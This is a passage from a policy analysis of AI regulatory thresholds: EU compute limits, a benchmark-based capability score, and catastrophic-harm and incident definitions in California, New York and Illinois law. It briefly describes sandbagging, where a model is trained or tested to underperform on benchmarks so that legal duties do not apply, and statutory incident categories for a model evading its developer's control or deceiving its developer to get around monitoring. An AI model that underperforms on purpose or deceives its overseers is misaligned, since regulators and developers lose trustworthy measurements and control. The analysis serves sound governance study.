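Reasoning at run time is the hardest of these techniques to fit into the test. Erben and colleagues exclude it from the compute count because, they argue, downstream companies apply it. But the provider of a reasoning model has trained it to reason at run time and often runs it too. The study suggests that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which would reveal at least some of these cases.

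### Should the threshold go up or down?

Erben and colleagues advise the Commission to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argue that 10²⁵ covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators have limited capacity to evaluate them. They suggest covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold twice a year. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold must allow for compute to double between reviews.

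The number of models above the line has grown quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos reported about 20 above 10²⁵ and none above 10²⁶ at the end of 2024. By April 2025 the figures were about 30 and 2, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Kumar and Manning also forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
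|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

To get these figures, they assumed that AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, estimated how much of it would go into training models for release, and divided that amount between large and small models in the proportions of 2017–2023. The totals don't directly measure the AI Office's workload, because some of the models will never reach the EU market and the underlying database leaves out models that are not notable enough. The uncertainty is also large. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10²⁵ for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ran from 25 to 2,007.

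Even so, the forecast shows that raising the threshold once would not be enough, because a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover about 81 models by the end of 2028, several times the target of 10 to 20. A relative threshold would come closer. Kumar and Manning expect that a law covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year. But developers could not be sure in advance whether the law would cover their models, and a leading company could shift the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large training run.

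The opposing argument is that the threshold should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and increasingly capable models therefore come in under a fixed threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year while the largest training runs grow fourfold. After two years, a threshold that started at 10²⁵ would have to be about 1.6 × 10²⁶ to keep pace with the largest runs, but about 1.1 × 10²⁴ to keep covering models of the same capability. These values differ by a factor of 144, so no single threshold could do both.

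The wording of the Act supports raising the threshold, because high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read it the same way. Lowering the threshold would bring in many small developers and overwhelm the regulator. Erben and colleagues add that the Commission can still designate dangerous models below the threshold. Designation therefore becomes more important as algorithms improve, but it has no fixed cut-offs and requires someone to notice the model first.

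The industry paper also calls the present threshold of 10²⁵ too blunt and asks for 10²⁶. For now, 10²⁵ still applies to providers. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July 2026 amendments did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no automatic formula for updating the threshold, and that no regulator has an independent technical means of checking the compute that companies report.

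### The American lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a higher threshold than the EU's, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No known model exceeded the general threshold when the order came out, so it was aimed at the next generation of models, while the EU's threshold soon covered some that were already on the market.

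In 2024, California's legislature added a cost threshold. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million, so a model could have exceeded the compute threshold without being covered. Falling prices would have widened the gap between the two thresholds. Erben and colleagues estimate that prices improve about 1.35-fold a year, which would cut the cost of the same training run to about $52 million after one year and $38 million after two.

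Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, asking whether a threshold should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. The same objection would apply to a test based on the developer's revenue, because two companies with very different revenues can release equally capable models, and a rich company can release a harmless one. Cost and revenue do help a legislature exempt companies that can't afford to comply.

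### Turning benchmark scores into one number

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, measure capability more directly. They propose a basket of six benchmarks and work through an example with four:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each;
- GPQA-diamond, hard questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour;
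- MATH-level-5, the most difficult level of a mathematics benchmark;
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can carry out longer software and machine-learning work with tools.

The method has five steps.

1. Run a wide range of models on all the benchmarks and put the results in a table. The example has 33 models.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average score and dividing by a measure of how widely the scores vary. This stops a benchmark from counting for more just because its scores are more spread out.
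3. Find the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. The study interprets it as general capability.
4. Use those weights to calculate a combined score for any new model.
5. Compare that score with the score of a reference model that the regulator considers to be on the borderline.

If *x* is a model's result on a benchmark, *m* the average result, *s* the measure of spread and *w* the weight, the combined score is the sum of *w*(*x* − *m*)/*s* over all the benchmarks. With results written as fractions between 0 and 1, this becomes:

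Score = 2.60 *x*₁ + 3.27 *x*₂ + 2.30 *x*₃ + 1.98 *x*₄ − 5.25

Here *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, in that order.

A score of zero is the average for the table, and a model with perfect results would score 4.90. After standardisation, the four benchmarks have almost equal weights, from 23 to 26 per cent. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier in the final formula because results on it vary least, so a percentage point there changes the score most. The first component accounts for 69 per cent of the variation in the table, which supports the idea of a general capability but leaves nearly a third out of the score.

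Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which sets the threshold at 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reach it. If the reference were o1-preview, a later OpenAI model that scored 2.79, only two would. The researchers call their choice arbitrary and say that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. A regulator can use the statistics to rank the models but still has to decide how far down the ranking the legal duties should extend.

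To save money, testing would stop early for weak models. A model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The rest would be tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 per cent respectively. Only models that passed this stage would be tested on the remaining benchmarks and receive a combined score. The percentages are illustrative, and the regulator could change them.

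### Two models, two answers

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the compute threshold. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 72 billion parameters. By the formula, it would cross the threshold only if Alibaba had trained it on more than 23 trillion tokens, about 50% more than Llama. If it had been trained on as many tokens as Llama, it would have used about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

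| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test (10²⁵ FLOP) | Above, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Below, unless it had more than 23 trillion training tokens |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| GPQA-diamond | 35.9% | 44.9% |
| MATH-level-5 | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| HumanEval | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Combined score | 0.52 | 1.11 |
| Benchmark test (GPT-4o, 0.99) | Below | Above |

For Llama, the calculation is 2.60 × 0.732 + 3.27 × 0.359 + 2.30 × 0.452 + 1.98 × 0.829 − 5.25, which comes to about 0.51. The study gives 0.52 because it uses unrounded weights.

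Llama does slightly better on two of the four benchmarks. Qwen's entire lead comes from the other two, which test difficult science and mathematics. It gains about 0.29 from GPQA-diamond and 0.35 from MATH-level-5. Giving more weight to general knowledge could put Llama ahead, so the choice of benchmarks can determine which company has legal duties.

Llama misses the early screening's 40 per cent cut-off on GPQA-diamond but just passes the 45 per cent cut-off on MATH-level-5. The proposal doesn't make clear whether a model is excluded for missing one cut-off or only for missing both. Llama's combined score is too low either way, but a legal text would need to specify the rule.

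The example supports a common objection to compute thresholds, that a smaller model can outperform a larger one because of better data or training methods. It doesn't show that the benchmark test is right about either model. The formula scores models on the abilities its four benchmarks measure, and nobody has shown that these are the abilities that make a model dangerous.

### How reliable is the combined score?

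Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their example as a proof of concept with many known failures. The clearest is the score for DeepSeek-R1, which came third from last with −2.66. The model kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, so the score reflects a faulty test set-up rather than the model's ability. Under the proposed rules, a provider could have used this result to show that one of the strongest models of early 2025 was far below the threshold.

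The researchers warn that there may be other such cases, and their table contains some likely ones. Three models scored below 10 per cent on MMLU-Pro, worse than random guessing among ten options. One of them, the small and much older Llama 2 7B, supposedly got 73 per cent on MATH-level-5, where GPT-4o got 48 per cent. The researchers filled a few gaps in the table with statistical estimates, which may explain that figure. Such errors affect every model's score, because the averages, spreads and weights all come from the same table.

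To test the method, the researchers added random noise, removed benchmarks and removed models, then compared the new rankings with the original. They used Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. Removing one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, so roughly 4 per cent of model pairs changed order. Removing two gave values as low as 0.80, or about 10 per cent of pairs. The researchers conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

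That is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but a legal test has to be reliable near the line. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94, just short of GPT-4o's 0.99. An extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it over the line. The study's mildest noise test used random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so random error could decide this model's status even if the method is stable for most of the 33 models. A regulator could set a margin around the line and require more tests for models inside it.

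### Deliberate underperformance and worn-out benchmarks

A provider might also lower its scores on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It could train the model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, or test it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. They would also prescribe exactly how to run each test. If the regulator got substantially better results with the provider's stated methods, the regulator's results would count. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would take them as a sign of a poor model.

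The last argument is weaker for a model close to the line, where a small loss on one benchmark could remove legal duties without putting off many customers. The early screening adds to the temptation to score low, since a provider can leave the process by failing a single stage. Repeat tests by the regulator are a stronger safeguard, especially with hidden questions, which the study also suggests. Prescribed methods work well for question-and-answer tests but are harder to write for tests in which a model uses tools, because the result depends heavily on the software around the model.

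Benchmarks also stop separating leading models once those models get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are all within one percentage point of the maximum. This rule may be too strict. The three best HumanEval results in their table were between 94 and 97 per cent, which doesn't meet it, yet by May 2025 they thought it plausible that the benchmark no longer distinguished leading models. They also suspected that MMLU-Pro was almost saturated. On MATH-level-5, a model from January 2025 had reached 95 per cent, so newer models can beat it by at most five percentage points.

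OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and published the results in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, and some of the problems were in leading models' training data. The research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a representative subset of 50, which Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using to save money, would contain about eight faulty problems.

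To deal with such trouble, the proposal calls for new benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. But changing the set of benchmarks also changes the averages and weights, so a score of 1.1 in one half-year doesn't mean the same as 1.1 in the next. The regulator would have to retest the reference model and all borderline models each time. Training compute doesn't need to be remeasured, because the number of operations a training run used, such as 3.8 × 10²⁵, doesn't change.

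### From capability to harm

Training compute and benchmark scores both rank models by capability, though compute does so less directly. Erben and colleagues write that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models as posing systemic risk. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether defenders benefit from it more than attackers, and how well hospitals, companies and governments can cope when it fails.

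Greater capability can raise or lower the risk of accidents. Heim and Koessler note that better models make fewer mistakes but that people rely on them more, and that nobody can yet say which effect is larger. Suppose 100 clinics use an older model that gives a wrong dose once in 1,000 consultations, and 1,000 clinics adopt a newer one that does so once in 5,000. If each clinic has 10,000 consultations a year, the older model gives 1,000 wrong doses and the newer one gives 2,000. The newer model would probably score higher on benchmarks. It does more harm only because ten times as many clinics use it, and neither training compute nor benchmark scores measure how widely a model is used.

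## How much harm is enough?

California, New York and Illinois also use training compute to choose which models to regulate. But their laws set a numerical threshold for "catastrophic" risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The wrong doses at the thousand clinics would not meet this definition even if they killed thousands of patients. The model must also have behaved in one of three listed ways, which do not include giving bad medical advice by mistake.

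### The numbers in American law

California enacted its law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

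- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires the harm and the behaviour to occur together, and its casualty threshold is more than 50 people. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead lists the harm figures alongside the three kinds of behaviour, as if any one of them were enough, and gives the casualty threshold as "50 or more".

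New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally set "critical harm" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's law almost word for word, as City & State New York (2025) reported, and legislators agreed to rewrite the act on that basis. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) uses California's definition, which lowers the casualty threshold to "more than fifty people". The legislative findings at the start of the two laws don't explain the choice of 50 rather than 100.

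Illinois adopted the same definition in July 2026 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common state-level model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply the same figures nationwide. That bill was still before House committees in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

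OpenAI's thresholds are much higher than those in the state laws. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave the same range for economic damage but referred only to "many individuals". Even if "thousands" means just 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" just $200 billion, these figures are 40 and 200 times those in the state laws. A chemical attack that killed 500 people could count as catastrophic under California law without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

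OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. A company can reasonably set priorities this way, but it can't use the higher figure to meet its duties under state law. The states require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws include no method for judging from a test result whether a model could cause 50 deaths, so a company that based its capability thresholds on thousands of deaths might set them too high. The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is closer to the statutes, since it defines systemic risk to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm".

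| Rule | Unit and number | Causal link | Harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Developer's activity will "materially contribute", in a single incident with a listed behaviour | Harm spread over several incidents; other behaviours; information already public; lawful federal activity; in California, also losses in the value of shares |
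| New York, repealed version | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | "Caused or materially enabled", with a stricter test if another person inflicts the harm | Harm other than through weapons of mass destruction or serious crimes by a model acting alone |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Same figures as the states | Same as the states | Same as California |
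| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition | None named in the definition |

Each pair of figures implies an exchange rate between people and money, because reaching either one has the same consequence. The rate is $20 million per victim in the state laws and $100 million at the bottom of OpenAI's ranges. Legislators probably didn't intend to put a price on a life. New York's repealed version implied $10 million per victim, and the rate doubled because the new version halved the number of victims and kept the same money figure. The laws also count a serious injury the same as a death but don't define "serious injury". If a poisoned water supply puts 60 people in hospital for one night, a company and a regulator could disagree about whether the harm meets the threshold.

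### One attack or a million frauds

Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a payments company and causes $1.2 billion in property damage. Other criminals use the same model to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each, $2 billion in all. In every case the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The attack meets the definition in all three states. Theft by false pretense is also on the list, and the frauds cause two-thirds more loss in total, but they don't meet the definition because each is a separate incident with a loss far below the $1 billion threshold.

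This assumes that the criminals work separately. If one gang ran all the frauds from a single set of instructions, a regulator could argue that the campaign was a single incident. None of the three laws defines "incident" on its own, so the answer might depend on how the gang had organised its work. New York's repealed definition had no single-incident rule and could have covered the frauds as a group.

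The rule against adding separate harms together keeps the test from mostly measuring a model's popularity. Without it, a developer with 100 million users would reach $1 billion if its users caused an average of $10 in damage each. A running total would also need a time limit, since even a small developer would reach the threshold eventually.

The rule also fits the narrow meaning of systemic risk in one respect, because it stops many unrelated harms from counting as one catastrophe. But harm can be concentrated in one incident without being systemic. An attack that destroys a $1.2 billion factory may leave every other company working normally. The rule could also miss systemic harm. In the clinics example, one fault in a model could kill two or three patients at each of hundreds of clinics over several weeks, and a lawyer could describe each death as a separate incident. A legislature could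 better capture systemic harm by adding up losses that occur within a fixed period and share a cause, such as the same fault in the same model. It would then have to say how similar two causes must be to count as the same.

Even that change wouldn't bring in the clinics, because the list of behaviours includes only murder, assault, extortion and theft. A doctor who killed patients through extreme carelessness might be guilty of manslaughter, which isn't on the list. The repealed New York text covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A sufficiently careless dosing error might have qualified, if no human had meaningfully intervened.

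### What "materially contribute" adds

Under a strict test of causation, a model causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose that a terrorist group has a 10 per cent chance of making a working chemical weapon on its own and a 15 per cent chance with a model's help. The model raises the chance of success by half. But for any group that succeeds, the chance that it needed the model is only one in three, because ten of every fifteen successes would have happened anyway. If a court required proof that the group would more likely than not have failed without the model, the developer would win every such case.

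"Materially contribute" avoids this result. The help has to matter, but the attack need not depend on it. The drafters set no minimum, so it is unclear whether raising the chance from 10 to 11 per cent would be enough.

The repealed New York text set a stricter test when another person inflicted the harm. The harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as a narrower liability standard than California's. A terrorist attack could easily fail this test, since very few of a model's users are terrorists and an attack is rarely the probable result of releasing the model.

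The nuclear industry offers a precedent for the broader approach. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that nuclear plant operators who fail to provide adequate security remain liable for harm that third parties cause. They argue that AI companies should likewise stay responsible when others misuse their systems. American law also caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which, they note, limits compensation but not the possible damage. The figures in the state AI laws determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose, not how much it has to pay, so a weak causal link is easier to defend there than in a claim for damages.

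The laws make an exception for information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore defend itself by pointing to a chemistry textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. In the EU, by contrast, a developer may compare its model with weaker ones if Hacker and colleagues are right about what "specific" means. The American rule prevents each company from using earlier models to excuse its own. The FRONTIER Act keeps this exception but replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that "is not publicly available", which could cover simple but unpublished advice.

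### What counts towards a billion dollars

The $1.2 billion attack might not reach the threshold if its cost included lost sales and wages. The states count damage to or loss of property, which they define as "tangible or intangible". Destroyed machines clearly qualify, and stolen data probably does. Lost sales are harder to fit into the definition. If $700 million of the $1.2 billion came from interrupted business, a company could argue that only $500 million counted. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" would cover the full amount.

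Under section 22757.16 of California's law, a loss in the value of equity doesn't count as damage to property or loss of it. If an attack destroyed $200 million of equipment and frightened investors into selling, so that the victim's shares lost $3 billion in value, only the $200 million would count. New York's amended act also has a section on loss of equity, and the FRONTIER Act makes the same exclusion in its definition of property. The exclusion seems sensible, because share prices can recover in a week, and counting their falls would make the severity of an attack depend on investor sentiment.

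Any money figure also gives more weight to rich places. Destroying 2,001 homes worth $500,000 each does more than $1 billion in damage, but where homes are worth $100,000, it takes more than 10,000 to do the same. The casualty figure partly corrects for this by counting each person equally, but it leaves out people who lose their homes and escape unhurt.

None of the definitions adjusts the money threshold for inflation, so it will slowly fall in real terms. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several definitions every year from 2027, but only to those that determine which models and developers the law covers, and "catastrophic risk" is not among them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and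 spending, but not its harm figures.

### When one death is enough

The states use lower thresholds to decide what developers must report after something has gone wrong. Their definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
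- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A single injury is enough in cases of theft and loss of control, and deception requires no injury. But a thief who copies a model's parameters may hurt nobody for months, and during that time the theft isn't reportable under the first part of the definition. The authorities would therefore be uninformed when they had the best chance of preventing harm. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both theft and loss of control. New York's repealed text also covered theft without injury if there was "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

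California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose a developer reaches that point on 3 June and confirms the incident on 9 June. Its report would be due by 6 June in New York and Illinois, but not until 24 June in California if "discovering" an incident there means confirming it. All three states require developers to disclose an incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

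Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition sets no large numerical threshold, so one patient's death would qualify if an AI system led to the wrong dose.

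This low threshold makes sense for a reporting rule. If 60 clinics each have one death in the same month, no clinic has much reason to suspect a shared cause, but an authority that receives all 60 reports can see that the clinics' products use the same model. With a threshold of 50 deaths in one incident, it would receive no reports. The drawback of a low threshold is that someone has to read many reports about unrelated events.

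The EU's Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different harms. After a provider learns that its model was involved, it has:

- 2 days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

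The order makes more sense as a ranking of urgency than of moral importance, since a failed power station comes before a death. Engineers may still be able to stop a failure from spreading through the power grid, and a company can still try to contain a breach. However, the words "serious and irreversible" narrow the most urgent category. If engineers restore the power after three days, a provider could argue that the disruption was reversible and that the 2-day deadline never applied, even if people who depend on electric medical equipment died in the meantime.

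The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own definitions in 2024. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which would include the theft of a model before anyone is hurt. An "AI incident" has actually caused harm, and a "serious AI incident" has caused death or other serious harm. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. This definition is closer to systemic risk than a casualty count is, because it compares the harm with the community's ability to handle it. Two hundred badly injured people could overwhelm a small island's only hospital, but a large city could divide them among several. A regulator could measure spare hospital beds, reserve power or emergency staff, but the OECD sets no threshold for any of them.

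### Grading different harms together

The American thresholds treat deaths and damage separately, so an incident that caused fifty deaths and exactly $1 billion in damage would meet neither. National risk registers, which governments use to compare dangers such as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks, avoid this problem by grading several kinds of harm on one scale. The United Kingdom's register has five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic, and covers deaths and injuries, economic costs and the disruption of essential services.

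| Level | Deaths | Cost | People without power or water for a day or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–9 | Under $10 million | Under 10,000 |
| 2 | 10–99 | $10 million to under $100 million | 10,000–99,999 |
| 3 | 100–999 | $100 million to under $1 billion | 100,000–999,999 |
| 4 | 1,000–9,999 | $1 billion to under $10 billion | 1 million to under 10 million |
| 5 | 10,000 or more | $10 billion or more | 10 million or more |

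Suppose a cyberattack kills 40 people, seriously injures nobody else, does $900 million in damage and cuts off power to 3 million people for two days. It reaches neither of the American figures. On the invented scale, it is at level 2 for deaths, level 3 for cost and level 4 for disruption. Its overall level would be 4 if a government used the highest grade, or 3 if it used the average. The highest grade is the safer rule for systemic risk, because a low death toll can bring down the average even when a vital service has failed.

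Bands also suit uncertain information better than a single threshold. In the first days after an attack, investigators may know only that the cost lies somewhere between $200 million and $800 million. That range is enough to place the attack at level 3. But a company whose duties began at level 4 would still have a reason to report a cost just below that level, such as $990 million, as it would under a single threshold.

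A scale also puts a price on lives. The table puts 100 deaths and $100 million at the bottom of the same level, which implies $1 million per death, a twentieth of the rate in the state laws. Moving each cost band up one row would put $1 billion beside 100 deaths and raise the rate to $10 million per death. Governments have to choose such a rate, and a published scale at least lets people object to it.

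The FRONTIER Act would require licensed outside assessors to judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and magnitude of both. An assessor might have to compare faster drug development with a small chance of a chemical attack, and the bill gives no common unit for doing so.

### Rights, elections and public trust

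Some harms don't fit easily into any column of such a table. If recruitment software unlawfully rejects 10,000 applicants, investigators can count the applicants, but the count doesn't show how many would have got the job. Even people who agree on every fact can disagree about whether this wrong is worse than unlawful surveillance of 100 journalists.

Elections create a different difficulty. Suppose that forged notices giving the wrong polling date reach 200,000 voters, and 1 per cent of them stay at home as a result. The 2,000 missing votes could change the winner if the margin is 1,500 votes, but not if it is 200,000. The deception is equally serious in both elections. A regulator that counted forged notices would treat the two alike, while one that looked at the outcome would act only on the first. In a real election, the regulator looking at the outcome would also struggle to find out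 how many people stayed at home because of the notices.

Pollsters can ask about public trust every month, but if the share of people who trust election results falls from 70 to 60 per cent, a new AI model is only one of many possible causes. A fall in trust can also be healthy, for instance when people learn to doubt videos that are often fake.

These difficulties are the main argument for leaving such harms to judgement. A threshold of 10,000 unlawful rejections would suggest that the first 9,999 didn't matter, although rights exist partly to protect people who are too few to win a vote. Courts already decide whether someone has breached a right by examining the facts and giving reasons. The AI Act's incident test relies on this kind of judgement, because it depends on whether an obligation was infringed and sets no minimum number of victims. The infringement doesn't have to be serious,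 as it does under the OECD's definition of a serious incident. But a court may take years to decide and the Code's deadline is 15 days, so the company has to judge its own conduct first.

The opposing argument is that companies and regulators will neglect what they don't measure. Carey, for example, predicts that companies will favour risks they can quantify. The state laws are consistent with this argument, since their definitions of catastrophic risk give precise figures for deaths and damage but don't mention discrimination, elections or public trust. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it moved the risks of manipulation into its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. The company monitors use after release for violations. OpenAI therefore no longer assesses manipulation under the framework before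 it releases a model.

The lack of a unit may not have caused the neglect. California's legislators may have left out elections because they wanted a narrow law that the governor would sign, and OpenAI may have believed that monitoring real use would reveal more about manipulation than tests before release. Drafters can also cover a harm without measuring it, as the EU's Code does by putting harmful manipulation on its mandatory list without a number. And a harm that has a good unit can still get too little attention. Radiation is easy to measure, yet research cited by Kierans and colleagues found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

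Still, the argument from neglect justifies collecting numbers, even where nobody can defend a threshold. A regulator could require a provider to report how many applicants its customers' software rejected, how long the fault lasted and how many people had a chance to appeal. For the forged notices, it could ask how many voters received them, how soon the authorities sent a correction and how close the election was. Officials would still have to judge how serious the harm was, but they would have to explain their judgement using figures that other people could check.

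## Can the probability of such harm be estimated in advance?

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Figures such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage cover only severity. They can't show on their own whether an unreleased model poses the risk, because almost any capable model could conceivably play some part in 50 deaths. If Model A raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by one in 100,000, and Model B raises it by one in 100, both could contribute to the same catastrophe, but Model B adds a thousand times as much risk.

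### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI companies mostly avoid estimating such probabilities. They use *capability thresholds*, which require extra safety measures once a model can do something specific, such as guide a novice through every stage of making a chemical weapon. A *risk threshold* instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage.

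Evaluators can test for a capability directly, but capability is only one factor in risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to. Without a common measure of risk, a company could accept ten times as much danger from cyberattacks as from chemical weapons without noticing.

The main problem with risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding, after the tests, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But like other thresholds, it gives the company a reason to report an estimate just below the limit.

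A limit is also of little use unless it specifies which harms it covers and over what period. A twelve-month period would suit the business year, but it could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old ones. If an AI company divided cyberattacks into thirty scenarios and applied the full limit to each, it could accept thirty times the intended risk.

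Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, and base most decisions on capability until risk estimates improve. This approach is sensible, but it still depends on those estimates. A company that underestimates the danger of a capability will set its capability threshold too high, and even perfect tests of the model won't reveal the mistake.

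### A worked example

The usual way to estimate risk is to split a scenario into parts that experts can judge separately. For example, criminals might break into the computer systems of groups of clinics, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. All figures in this example are invented.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 |
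| Success rate without the model | 2 per cent |
| Success rate with the model | 3 per cent |
| Harm per successful attack | $20 million |

The groups make 200 attempts a year. Without the model, four succeed and cause $80 million in harm. With it, six succeed and cause $120 million. The added harm is the number of attempts, times the change in the success rate, times the harm per success:

50 × 4 × (0.03 − 0.02) × $20 million = $40 million a year

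This assumes that the model affects only the success rate. If it also made attacks easy enough to attract 25 more groups, nine attacks would succeed and the added harm would rise to $100 million.

Now suppose the best available estimates are 20 to 200 groups and a cost of $5 million to $50 million per success. The added harm is $4 million a year if both low values are right and $400 million if both high values are right, so two tenfold uncertainties combine into a hundredfold one.

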